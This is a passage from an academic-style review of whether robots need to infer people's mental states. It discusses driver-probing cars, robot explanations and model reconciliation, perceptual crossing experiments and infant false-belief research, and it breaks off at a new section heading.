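Jung cites Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 work as evidence that a car can handle traffic by "modeling social dynamics rather than internal states", but Sadigh and colleagues describe it differently. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues combine the two methods and write that the robot uses a person's actions as "observations of her underlying utility function parameters". The probing paper has "human internal state" in its title, and its formula rewards the car for learning about that state.

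Jung's description fits the first method better. Once the driver's reward function is in place, the car doesn't need to infer anything about the particular person in the next lane, only to forecast how she will respond to each action it might take. A neural network trained on enough traffic recordings could supply that forecast without any variable for what drivers want, and the rest of the planner could stay the same. So the first method attributes desires to drivers, but the task doesn't require it to.

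A defender of mentalizing can answer that a reward function is useful in situations the recordings don't cover. Someone who wants to avoid collisions will probably try to avoid them on an unfamiliar road too. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that predicting behaviour without internal states takes more data and generalises less well. Their study did not test this empirical claim, and the result could differ between lane changes and conversation.

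The probing method is harder to separate from mentalizing, because the car has to store information about this driver that explains her responses. One could say that φ labels a pattern of responses rather than a mental state, but the computation would be the same either way, as with the intentional stance.

The probing work does count against the sufficiency assumption. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) gives an especially clear example. A simulated driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second starts behind an autonomous car going 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated her preferred speed at 19.86, while one that alternated watching with probing estimated it at 23.56. The passive car treated her speed as evidence of her preference even though it was holding her back, and it would have had to change its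 own behaviour to find out what she wanted.

An onlooker could learn as much from the exchange as the car did, and the same was true of the woman's remark about her mug. The evidence therefore counts only against the idea that a robot can learn what it needs by watching people who are left undisturbed.

Jung writes that in interaction "every move is a probe", meaning that each move helps to shape what is going on as well as to reveal it. In Sadigh and colleagues' model, however, the driver is attentive or distracted before the car does anything, and the probe only reveals which, so their work does not show that meaning emerges from the exchange. They acknowledge that the car may change a real driver's state, for example if a nudge makes a defensive driver more aggressive. They did not test whether people accept being probed, or what people take a nudge to mean, which researchers have since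 studied in videos of self-driving cars in traffic.

### Learning to coordinate without a partner model

A robot can also use reinforcement learning to acquire a policy that maps what it senses directly to how it moves, without explicitly forecasting what the other person will do. Busch and colleagues' button-pressing robot learned in a similar way, but its task was short, harmless and easy to repeat.

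Learning to walk through a crowd takes many attempts, and many of them end in collisions, so researchers usually train navigation policies on simulated pedestrians. Poddar and colleagues point out that these simulated people often know everything about their surroundings and all follow the same rules, which can produce behaviour that would be unsafe on a real robot. In one widely used simulator, the simulated people give way so readily that an agent that made no attempt to avoid them was safer than the agents that did. A robot trained there could learn to expect people to always get out of the way. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a planner that assumed constant velocity outperformed recent policies of this kind.

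One robot in Stratton and colleagues' study ignored people, which is the extreme case of having no partner model. They included it partly because such robots had done reasonably well in simulation. A robot like that can cross a room efficiently if everyone else avoids it, and if only its speed is measured, this will look like coordination. Stratton and colleagues also measured the people, and found that more efficient navigation by the robot often made them slower and less comfortable.

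## What does a robot need to know about people in order to explain itself?

When a robot stops halfway across a room or takes an odd route, people want to know why. Legible motion can show which cup an arm is reaching for, but not why the robot is fetching that cup instead of the one in the cupboard. The robot has to explain that, usually in words. A useful explanation supplies what the listener doesn't already know, so the robot seems to need some idea of what the listener knows.

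### How people explain robots

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the psychologist Bertram Malle's scheme for how people explain intentional actions. Suppose a robot puts a mug in the dishwasher. People could explain this by giving the robot's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires behind the action, such as that it thought the mug was dirty and wanted to clean it. They could also give the causal history of those reasons, for example that the manufacturer programmed the robot to tidy up after meals. Or they could say what enabled the action to succeed, such as a gripper that fits the mug's handle.

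Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people will expect artificial agents to explain themselves in the same terms as humans do, because people assign human-like traits to them. Their 2019 study of how people explain robots relied on a qualitative analysis of verbal explanations, according to Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025). Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* cites the 2019 study as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots the way they explain one another. The paper recommends that robots explain their intentional actions by citing beliefs and desires.

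Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one robot and wrote an explanation for each of ten actions. The robot was either Toyota's HSR, which looks like a machine with an arm, the humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Kopecka and Such classed 64% of the explanations for the HSR as anthropomorphic, meaning they implied mental capacities such as perceiving, wanting or knowing. The figure was 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Feelings came up only four times in the 1,800 explanations.

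These percentages depend on classifying answers generously. "The fridge was empty" counted as perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as desire, though neither mentions a mental state. Kopecka and Such could reply that an empty fridge explains the robot's action only if the robot noticed it was empty. But people also say that a thermostat turns on the heating to keep the house warm, and few of them think the thermostat wants anything. The study is better evidence that people expect robots to cite purposes and circumstances than that they expect robots to talk about their minds.

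A study of cars also found that people value explanations that give a purpose. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained what cars did in 14 scenarios, and 356 others rated the explanations. The raters preferred explanations that gave the car's purpose to ones that described how things might have gone differently. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

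None of this shows that thinking about a robot's beliefs and desires helps people predict what it will do. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, treat that as a separate question that researchers had hardly studied. They also distinguish it from whether people believe robots have minds. For example, someone watching a cartoon can see that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks for stealing his popcorn without believing that a drawing has feelings.

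### What can the robot see?

To predict a robot's behavior from its beliefs, a person has to know what it has perceived. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (2021), Thellman and Ziemke argue that this is a serious difficulty for social robots because most people don't know how a robot's sensors and software work. For example, a robot with eyes on its face may be using a camera in its chest, and it may detect a person in the dark but fail to detect a glass door.

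Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, adapted the false-belief task to test how well people cope. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets with a ball in one of them. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of Pepper, silently moved the ball to the other basket, and asked Pepper where it was. Before Pepper pointed, an eye tracker recorded which of its arms participants looked at, as a sign of which basket they expected it to choose.

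When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 participants who looked at an arm in time expected Pepper to point to the old basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, four expected the old basket and six the new one, which is about what guessing would produce. So participants assumed that Pepper could not see through an opaque curtain, but were unsure whether it could see through a transparent one. (A similar experiment on hearing is hard to interpret, because the paper's description of its results contradicts its account of what those results would mean.)

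Thellman and Ziemke then showed participants a Pepper that did the opposite of what a person would do. It found the ball despite the opaque curtain or failed to find it despite the transparent one. Only 26% of participants' predictions were right on the first trial, compared with 64% after they had seen Pepper answer once and between 69% and 75% over the next three trials.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unusual perception, but participants could have improved without thinking about perception. One Pepper always pointed to the ball and the other always pointed to the empty basket, so a participant only had to notice which kind of Pepper was in the video. One could separate the two explanations by changing the situation, for example by taking the curtain away. Participants would then expect Pepper to find the ball if they had learned that it could not see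 through transparent material, but not if they had learned that it always pointed to the wrong basket.

An obvious remedy is to tell people about the robot's abilities in advance. In a final experiment, participants predicted correctly 63% of the time when they had read a sentence about what Pepper could or could not perceive, and 44% of the time when they had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke suggest that verbal information may be of limited value. But the experiment produced only 74 usable predictions in total, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The information did make a significant difference in the trial with the opaque curtain.

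### Beliefs about beliefs

People can also overestimate what a robot knows about other minds. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) showed 155 people a video in which somebody deliberately distracted Pepper and moved a ball hidden under one of two cups. Of these, 19% predicted that Pepper would still find the ball. The researchers infer that these people implicitly credited Pepper with a second-order belief, which is a belief about someone else's mental state, because Pepper would have to realise that the person was trying to deceive it. Thellman and de Graaf point out that robots mostly act on information about objects and events and arguably have no working theory of mind.

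The perceptual belief problem suggests another possible explanation for the prediction. Somebody who thought Pepper had a camera in the back of its head would also expect it to find the ball. Still, participants who made the prediction were later less willing to accept unfair offers from a virtual Pepper in a game about dividing resources. When asked directly, they did not rate the robot's ability to reason about beliefs differently from other participants. A questionnaire could therefore miss a misunderstanding that affects how someone treats a robot.

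To be understood, a robot may have to correct people's ideas about itself as well as about their surroundings. Saying "I was looking the other way and didn't see you move the ball" would do both, but the robot has to recognise that the person needs to hear it.

### Finding the difference between two models

Model reconciliation is a method for choosing what a robot says to explain its plan. The robot compares its own model of the situation with its estimate of the person's model, and points out differences between them.

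Suppose the woman from the earlier example asks for coffee in her favourite mug. The robot's records show that the mug is in the dishwasher, that the dishwasher has finished its cycle, and that the scissors are in a drawer. It therefore plans to take the mug out and pour the coffee. It estimates that she thinks the mug is in the cupboard, the dishwasher is full of dirty dishes and the scissors are on the table.

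The robot first works out what the best plan would be if her model were right. If that plan matched its own, it would have nothing to explain. Here the plans differ, so it tries correcting her model and checks whether its own plan would then be best.

| Correction to her model | Best plan in the corrected model | Same as the robot's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Take the mug from the cupboard | No |
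| The mug is in the dishwasher | Take it out and wash it | No |
| The dishwasher has finished | Take the mug from the cupboard | No |
| Both of these | Take it out and pour the coffee | Yes |

Correcting her belief about the scissors changes nothing, so the robot doesn't mention them. The smallest explanation that works is "Your mug is in the dishwasher, and it's clean." The robot has at most eight combinations of corrections to check when there are three differences, but more than a million when there are 20. It can try single corrections first, then pairs, and stop as soon as one works.

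The method needs a good estimate of her model. If the robot wrongly assumes she knows the dishwasher has finished, it will tell her only where the mug is, and she may think the mug is dirty. The method also assumes that she would judge a plan roughly as the robot's planner does. If she thinks the robot's arm can't open the dishwasher, the plan won't make sense to her, whatever the robot tells her about the mug.

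In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs much less information about the person. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that people with severe motor impairments can use for everyday tasks. They argue that it is unrealistic to expect users to describe everything they believe about the kitchen and the robot, so the system waits for a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" The question shows that the user thinks there is a greenish cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it.

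A language model picks out the object and the action, and compares them with the robot's own records in a fixed order:

1. It checks whether the robot knows that kind of object. The robot in the study did not know about toy pineapples.
2. It checks whether the robot can already do what the user wants. If so, the user was mistaken, and the robot says so.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object. The robot may know about mugs but not have detected the purple one.
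4. It checks whether something is blocking the action. For instance, the robot can't pour from a thermos that it isn't holding. If nothing is blocking the action, the robot says that it has not been trained to do it.

The user can then disagree. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the robot hasn't detected an object, the system can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. So the robot's model of the situation may be the one that needs correcting. In the coffee example, if the dishwasher had broken down before it finished, the robot's explanation would have replaced the woman's true belief with a false one.

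Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object. When something was blocking an action, it was correct in about 79% of cases, and about 78% of its recovery suggestions were correct. Some errors occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as an Ikea bag. Giving the model a glossary of such terms raised the score for blocked actions to about 92%.

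One of the researchers and the language model that had generated the answers both scored them, and the final score was the average of the two. Their scores agreed closely, but the model was partly marking its own work. In the tests on the real wheelchair, the experimenters gave the commands themselves. The study therefore shows that the system can usually find the right mismatch, but not that its intended users would find the explanations helpful.

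Besch and colleagues also gave the same language model a picture from the robot's camera and a general description of the robot, but not its records. It did considerably worse on every test, which is unsurprising because the answers depended on the records. The result matters for the sufficiency assumption because a clear view of a closed drawer doesn't reveal that the robot has listed it as open. The inside-out assumption, by contrast, holds almost by design for a robot like this, because its behaviour comes from stored entries that nobody can see. Jung's objections to that assumption are mainly about people, and a robot can still report what is in its own database.

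### Does the explanation match the reasoning?

An explanation can make sense to the listener and still be wrong about why the robot acted. Suppose a robot avoids the hall and tells a woman that the floor is wet. She dries the floor, but the robot keeps avoiding the hall because the real cause was something it learned in training. She has wasted her time and still can't predict what the robot will do.

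Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, propose treating theory of mind in robots as a form of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, and holding it to the same standards. They checked eight studies against seven criteria, including whether explanations are plausible to people and whether they truthfully reflect the system's decision process (fidelity). All eight studies met the plausibility criterion, but none met the fidelity criterion or reported how many interactions succeeded and failed.

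The marking rules used by Bauer and colleagues are crude. Any study that included a human evaluation passed on both plausibility and brevity. Any study with at least 100 participants passed on two further criteria, which are supposed to measure whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly and whether similar cases get similar explanations. A large number of participants doesn't show either, so a pass is weak evidence that a study's explanations meet the criteria.

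Among the eight studies, the failures to pass for fidelity are more informative, though one of these judgments may be harsh. Yuan and colleagues' scout game did examine whether explanations helped players work out what the scouts believed. The criticism fits the toy-tidying study by Angelopoulos and colleagues better, because participants' ratings of transparency could not show whether the robot's scripted sentences matched its calculations.

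We probably can't expect a robot's explanations to be completely faithful. Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, points out that explanations are by nature incomplete approximations of how a system reached its decision. A more practical test is to change whatever the robot cited and see whether its behaviour changes. The robot in the hall fails this test. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair passed a small version of it. When the experimenters corrected the record that the wheelchair had cited as the reason for a blocked action, the action became available and the wheelchair carried it out.

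This test also helps with the dispute over whether robots should talk about their beliefs and desires. Kopecka and Such suggest that a robot might use less humanlike terms when people are likely to overestimate its abilities. Thellman and de Graaf favour the language of beliefs and desires because people find it familiar. "I thought the drawer was open" is familiar, and it is accurate if the robot's record of the drawer controls what it does. One of Kopecka and Such's participants gave an answer for Nadine that was close to "I was fed up with being inside". That explanation would be misleading from a robot with nothing corresponding to boredom.

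### Explaining together

So far, the robot has mostly worked out an explanation and then delivered it. On another view, the speaker and listener build an explanation together. The listener asks a question, looks confused or objects, and the speaker rephrases or adds something until both are satisfied. For example, *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) outlines an architecture that lets a robot justify its behaviour in dialogue, with explanations that follow its actual decisions. The wheelchair's exchange about the drawer is another modest example, because neither the user nor the robot could have resolved the problem alone.

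This could be a better way to update a model of the listener. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.7 chance that the woman knows the dishwasher has finished, so it tells her only that her mug is in there. She frowns. If she would frown 10% of the time when she knew and 80% of the time when she didn't, the chance that she didn't know rises from 0.3 to about 0.77, so the robot adds that the mug is clean. The robot makes the same kind of inference as in the earlier kitchen example, using her reaction to the explanation as new evidence.

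But a robot could have said the same thing by following a simple rule to give the next relevant fact when the listener frowns. It would need to recognise confusion, but not to estimate what she believed. The rule would work less well if she was frowning because she had changed her mind about the coffee, since the robot would go on telling her about the dishwasher. A robot with a model of her could consider that she had changed her mind, provided its designers had included that possibility. A robot without such a model could instead ask her what was wrong.

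The wheelchair falls between these two designs. Besch and colleagues say that it needs no explicit model of the user, but also that it implicitly estimates one when it finds the mismatch behind a question. Both descriptions are fair, because the system infers one thing the user believes and answers from that, without a fuller picture of the user's mind. It still relies on mentalizing, though much less than a system that keeps a map of everything a person thinks is in the house. Besch and colleagues did not compare the wheelchair with a system that kept such a map, so their results do not show how much a fuller model would add.

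A fuller model would probably matter most when the person doesn't ask anything. The wheelchair's method begins with a question, and people ask questions when something surprises them. Someone who assumes the robot can see a glass on the floor has no reason to ask whether it can. To warn them before it drives into the glass, the robot would have to know about the gap in its perception and expect them to be unaware of it. It would also have to know the glass was there, and if it can't see the glass, only the person can tell it.

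## Do people understand one another by inferring mental states?

Besch and colleagues' wheelchair needed to infer only one belief from each question, and people seem to need even less for much of the day. When someone holds out a cup, the other person usually just takes it, without any sense of having worked out why it was offered. If the mentalizing assumption is right, taking the cup still depends on an inference about the other person's mind. Several philosophers and psychologists deny this, and Jung builds on their work.

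### Seeing instead of inferring

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued in 2001 that people mostly understand others by engaging with them. Jung cites Gallagher for the idea that understanding others is "a form of embodied practice" rather than simulation or inference. Gallagher accepts that people sometimes reason in a detached way about what others think, but regards this as the exception. A detective reasons this way, and so does someone whose friend has stopped answering messages.

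The argument rests partly on experience, since people rarely notice themselves theorising about a friend or imagining being that friend. It also rests on early face-to-face exchanges in which a baby and a caregiver take turns making sounds and expressions, which developmental psychologists call "primary intersubjectivity". In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) review evidence that these exchanges are under way by two or three months, years before children can say where Maxi will look for his chocolate. If babies can take part in social life that early, it must be possible without the reasoning that the Maxi task tests.

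Gallagher has also applied the argument to social robots. He thinks the question of whether people theorise about or simulate one another at all matters more than the question of which method a designer should give a robot.

As part of his alternative to inference, Gallagher proposes that people can perceive one another's mental states directly. On this view, someone who watches a child's face crumple sees that the child is upset, without first seeing a movement and then working out its cause. This contradicts Premack and Woodruff's assumption that nobody can observe mental states, at least for states as visible as a child's distress.

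This removes the inference but stays close to the sufficiency assumption, since an onlooker could also see the distress. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) think Gallagher recognises the importance of interaction but says too little about what it contributes.

They compare two experiments with babies. In the first, a mother who has been playing with her baby suddenly holds still with a blank face, and the baby becomes distressed. Direct perception can explain this, because the mother's face no longer expresses anything. In the second, by Murray and Trevarthen, mother and baby see each other over a live video link until the researchers switch the baby's screen to a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. Her face is as expressive as before, but it no longer responds to what the baby does, and the baby becomes seriously upset. The baby has lost the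 exchange with its mother, which her expressions alone cannot supply.

### Two people in a corridor

De Jaegher and Di Paolo start from the idea that living things find meaning by acting, which they call sense-making. A person learns that a sponge is soft by squeezing it, while an ant, which can't squeeze it, finds only solid ground. When two people interact, each person's movements affect what the other can make sense of. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making, defined as "the coordination of intentional activity in interaction", and they say it can produce meanings neither person could have produced alone.

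Their best-known example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and want to get past each other. Both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each sidestep leaves them face to face, which makes another matching sidestep likely. The encounter keeps itself going although both people are trying to end it. It stops when one of them does something other than sidestep, such as inviting the other to go first.

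De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that an interaction can have a pattern that is not found in either person's intentions. This is true of two people who keep blocking each other's way in a corridor, since neither intends to. But the example does not show that they aren't inferring each other's intentions. If each sensibly predicts that the other will stay on the side they have just moved to, both will step to the free side and meet again.

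Another of De Jaegher and Di Paolo's examples has the same difficulty. Two colleagues are talking over a video link with a short delay. One praises a presentation, hears nothing, and adds that it was good if you like that sort of work. The other, who may have been just as enthusiastic, then agrees in lukewarm terms. The delay has produced an opinion that perhaps neither of them held at the start. Yet they explain the first speaker's retreat by saying that she was "anticipating a disagreement", and to anticipate disagreement is to attribute a mental state. The interaction shaped the result, but mentalizing seems to have been one of the steps.

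### Strangers on a line

*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) tested how people recognise one another with nearly all identifying cues removed. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) gives a full account of the experiment, which researchers call perceptual crossing.

Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms, each with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse left or right moved them along an invisible line, 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to make a loop. Whenever they passed over something, they felt a tap on a finger of the other hand. The tap was always the same, whatever they touched. Each person could meet three things, all four pixels wide:

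- The partner, who felt a tap at the same moment.
- A copy, which stayed 50 pixels from the partner and moved exactly as the partner did. When someone touched the copy, the partner felt nothing.
- A fixed object, which only that person could feel.

Participants knew that there was a fixed object, a moving object and a partner, but not that the moving object copied the partner's movements. They had to click whenever they thought they had met the partner. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (Lerique, 2022) compares touching the partner to making eye contact, and touching the copy to looking at someone who is looking away.

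Ten pairs took part. Lenay and Stewart matched each click to the taps in the two seconds before it.

| Object | Share of taps | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Copy | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct. Participants clicked on the partner about three times as often as on the copy because they met the partner about three and a half times as often. The last column shows that they could not recognise the partner, since a tap from the partner was no more likely to lead to a click than a tap from the copy.

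They met so often because of how people explore by touch. Someone who feels a tap usually turns back to find the thing again. When two partners cross, both feel a tap and turn back, so they keep crossing. When one person crosses the copy, only that person turns back. The partner carries on, taking the copy along, so it has usually gone by the time the first person returns. People can find a fixed object again, but they soon recognise it because it never moves. Participants tended to click on something they kept meeting whose position wasn't fixed. This rule could fail if the partner happened to be moving back and forth over some other object, because the copy then moved back and forth too and could pass for the partner.

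Lenay and Stewart conclude that the individuals failed at the task while the pair succeeded. What one participant could detect cannot explain the result, because the information in the taps was nearly the same for partner and copy. The result bears less clearly on the sufficiency assumption. The computer recorded both people's movements, and anyone who studied the recording could tell when the partners had met, although a passive observer could not have brought the meeting about.

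### Can individuals tell the difference?

The experiment's results make it difficult to draw conclusions about understanding. Excluding clicks on the fixed object, 74% of clicks were on the partner, but someone who clicked at random whenever a moving object touched them would have scored about 78%. *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami, 2014) reports that critics have made this kind of objection. The interaction brought the partners together, but neither seems to have understood anything as a result.

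Lenay and Stewart tried to solve the problem by giving each object its own sound: a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell. Twenty people explored the line for two minutes at a time and then said which sound belonged to which object. They identified all three correctly in 65% of the first sessions and 85% of the fourth. The participants themselves could now tell which was which, but as Froese and colleagues point out, they could have done so by noticing which moving sound came up more often.

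Froese and colleagues instead kept the taps identical and changed the task. Seventeen pairs played as teams, told to help each other, and each player could click only once per one-minute trial. Players now clicked after 1.17% of taps from the partner, compared with 0.65% from the copy and 0.20% from the fixed object. So they could distinguish the partner from the copy, though their clicks still depended heavily on meeting the partner more often. They touched the partner 5.7 times as often as the copy and were 1.8 times as likely to click after each touch, which together made clicks on the partner about ten times as common.

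Players also rated how clearly they had experienced the partner's presence when they clicked, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.11 when both players in a trial clicked correctly and 2.75 when only one did. Players who clicked correctly when their partner did not reported no clearer an experience than players who clicked wrongly. Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, found a similar pattern with ten new pairs. Players reported a clear experience after 44% of correct clicks when the partner also clicked correctly, after 20% when the partner did not, and after 16% of wrong clicks. A separate team led by Hermans found that adolescents' experience was also strongest when both players clicked correctly.

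The pattern has now appeared in three samples, so it is probably real. Froese and colleagues take it as evidence that one person's experience of another consists partly of their interaction, and the 2020 paper raises the possibility that two people can share a single experience. A simpler explanation is that smoother turn-taking in some trials gave both players better evidence and made both more confident. In the 2014 study, players had taken turns more smoothly before clicks in trials where both were right.

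The size of the basic effect also varies. In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism* (2018), participants encountered the partner 96 times on average and the copy 86 times, a much smaller gap than in the original experiment.

### Agents that prefer each other

Researchers have also built simulated agents that do the task. In early versions, including Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka's *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* (2007), an evolutionary process selected agents, and they came to cross each other more and more often. Fernando and colleagues object that the scoring rewarded agents for being near the other agent, so it already specified which object was the partner.

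Fernando and colleagues therefore trained agents by reinforcement learning with rewards that did not identify the partner. One was a curiosity reward, which an agent received mainly for being surprised when it had been confident of what would happen next. Curious agents did not come to prefer each other, because the other objects could surprise them too. Another reward was given when an agent's movements affected the touches it felt afterwards, and when the touches it felt affected its movements. An agent can't get this reward from a fixed object and gets little of it from a copy, so the agents learned to spend most of their time with each other.

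In another task, one agent received a signal showing which half of the loop the other agent should be in, and only the first agent earned points when the other was there. The reward for mutual influence gave the second agent its only reason to cooperate, and it meant the first could lead the second to the correct half by interacting with it there.

None of these agents had an explicit estimate of what its partner believed or wanted, so responsive partners can find and even steer each other without one. But the second agent went to the correct half because it got its reward there, and nothing suggests that it understood the first agent's goal. The researchers also specified by hand what counted as influence. Each agent had learned to deal with one particular partner, and the researchers do not expect its behaviour to carry over to strangers, whom people deal with regularly.

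### What defenders of mentalizing can reply

Failing to notice an inference is poor evidence that none took place, since people don't notice how their visual system estimates distances either. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) says people often use their mentalizing abilities subconsciously, and a defender can say that they do so when they take an offered cup. This rebuts Gallagher's appeal to experience, but it doesn't show that the hidden inference exists. The same paper notes that adults often fail to consider another person's perspective, partly because doing so strains working memory. If reasoning about beliefs is that demanding, people are unlikely to do it every time they exchange waves in a hallway, though inferring a simple goal may take much less effort.

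A second reply distinguishes between enabling understanding and being part of it. A lamp enables someone to read a letter but is not part of their understanding of it. In the same way, turning round after each tap may bring two partners together and give them evidence, while any understanding happens in each partner's head. The perceptual crossing results have prompted much debate on this point, including Michael and Overgaard's commentary *Interaction and Social Cognition*.

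I think the reply succeeds against the experiments so far. In the 2009 version, the interaction accounted for nearly all of the separation between partner and copy, but participants could not tell which was which, so it is hard to say that they understood anything. In the 2014 version, players did recognise the partner, but a defender can say that they inferred the partner's presence from how the thing they touched responded. To show that interaction is part of understanding, an experiment would need people to clearly understand something in a way that no account of their individual judgements could explain.

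In *Beyond Single-Mindedness*, Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and colleagues (2023) doubt that any aspect of cognition can be fully understood by looking at single minds, and they want those who think otherwise to prove it. They also cite modelling in which speakers who can query and correct each other need far less computation to work out what was meant. That is a good reason to study interaction, but a defender of mentalizing can accept it, because it implies that conversation reduces the computation needed for inference while still leaving some inference to do.

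The third reply is that interaction cannot help in some cases. Someone who finds a puzzling note has to work out what the writer meant after the writer has left. A deceiver may be present and very responsive, but the responses are part of the deception. In Wimmer and Perner's stories, the character who wanted to mislead a rival had to consider what the rival would come to believe. De Jaegher and Di Paolo accept that a theory of social understanding should include working out someone's intentions from a distance. They object that psychologists have treated it as the whole subject, and they place encounters on a spectrum from mostly individual to fully shared sense-making.

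After these concessions, few people still defend either the strict mentalizing assumption or the claim that people never infer mental states. The remaining disagreement is about how much of ordinary social life each process accounts for, which none of the experiments above measures. Brain imaging does suggest that taking part in an interaction differs from watching one. *Social Cognition through the Lens of Cognitive and Clinical Neuroscience* reports that taking part activates a more extensive network of brain areas. But the larger network could be doing either more inference or less.

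### What infants know about false beliefs

Gallagher's developmental argument depends on mentalizing arriving late, but Onishi and Baillargeon published evidence in 2005 that it might not. *Emergence unleashed* (Allen, Baran and Esendemir, 2025) describes how 15-month-old infants watched an adult reach into a box for an object. While the adult was away, the object moved to a second box. Some infants then saw the adult reach into the first box, and others saw the adult reach into the second. Those who saw the adult reach into the second box looked longer, as though they had expected the adult to act on a false belief.

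This would put false-belief understanding more than two years earlier than the task with Maxi does. Other researchers found similar signs with tasks that did not depend on how long infants looked. Since then, as Allen and colleagues recount, critics have questioned both the reliability and the validity of all the new infant tasks. Allen and colleagues accept that the looking-time result has been repeated, but repeating it does not settle what it means, and at least three explanations are available:

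- Infants may have learned a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. The rule mentions no beliefs.
- Infants may attribute false beliefs much as adults do, and fail the spoken task until they are about four because they struggle to select the right answer and hold back the wrong one.
- People may have two systems. A fast, inflexible one works from infancy, and a slower one that handles beliefs proper develops years later.

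Apperly and Butterfill offer the third explanation. They propose that the early system tracks "registrations", which are relations between a person, an object and a place. An infant can note that the adult registered the object in the first box, and expect the adult to reach there, without any idea of what a belief is.

The difference between understanding beliefs and tracking only registrations shows up in mistakes about identity, as Zawidzki explains in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*. Suppose Charly and Samantha are the same person, and a man thinks that Charly is in Baltimore. Someone who understands beliefs will not conclude that he thinks Samantha is in Baltimore, since he may not know that she is Charly, but someone who tracks only registrations will, because a registration connects the man to the person herself, regardless of the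 name he knows her by.

Butterfill and Apperly proposed to test this without words, using a doll that looks different from each side, so that an onlooker could mistake it for two dolls. Zawidzki doubts that the test would work, because a child could treat the two sides as two objects stuck together and think only that the onlooker had missed the join. He also questions whether tracking registrations counts as "theory of mind", because a relation between a person and a place need not be a hidden inner state.

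If Zawidzki is right, someone could pass many false-belief tasks by watching, without mentalizing or interacting. Gallagher and the defenders of mentalizing both tend to overlook this. Some robots already do something similar. Kolb and colleagues' household robot stored where the person had probably last seen each object, which is nearly a list of registrations.

Allen and colleagues favour a fourth view, that children first learn to interact successfully with others and later come to understand minds through reflection and culture. This view would fit Gallagher's position. The infant studies can't show whether it or one of its rivals is right, partly because the infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment could only watch.

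### What a robot designer can take from this

How people understand one another does not settle how a robot should understand them. A robot can estimate a person's goal by inverse planning even if no human has ever done so, and the estimate is good if it is accurate and arrives in time. A robot also may not be able to rely on the process that let human partners succeed on an invisible line. That process worked because both partners were searching for each other and turned round promptly. Those conditions would not hold if the robot reacted half a second late or the person wasn't looking for it.

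Psychology matters more to a robot's design when the robot's method includes a claim about people. Legible motion is the clearest case, because Dragan and Srinivasa's formula predicts what an observer will conclude. If people judge whether something is dealing with them partly by whether it responds, a robot could follow a legible path and still seem not to be dealing with them, like the copy on the line. The higher ratings for the adaptive robots in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study fit this idea, but those robots also got out of the way more, which may explain the ratings instead.

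A robot version of Murray and Trevarthen's experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. A robot could greet a series of people across a counter, sometimes live and sometimes by replaying its movements from an earlier greeting, so that the gestures were the same and only its responsiveness differed. If people understood the replay as well as the live robot and were just as comfortable with it, designers could concentrate on the gestures. If not, making the gestures clearer would not fix the problem.

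## Is the meaning of an action settled before anyone responds?

In the experiment with the replayed greeting, a robot's wave counts as a greeting whether or not anyone returns it. Jung disputes this, arguing that a raised hand has the potential to be a greeting and becomes one when somebody responds to it that way. If Jung is right, the sufficiency assumption is wrong, because someone who has seen only the wave cannot identify a meaning it doesn't have yet.

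The argument comes from two related traditions in sociology. Ethnomethodology, which Harold Garfinkel founded, studies the practical methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis from it in the early 1970s. Conversation analysts record ordinary interactions and closely study how people treat and answer each move.

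### "Are you still working?"

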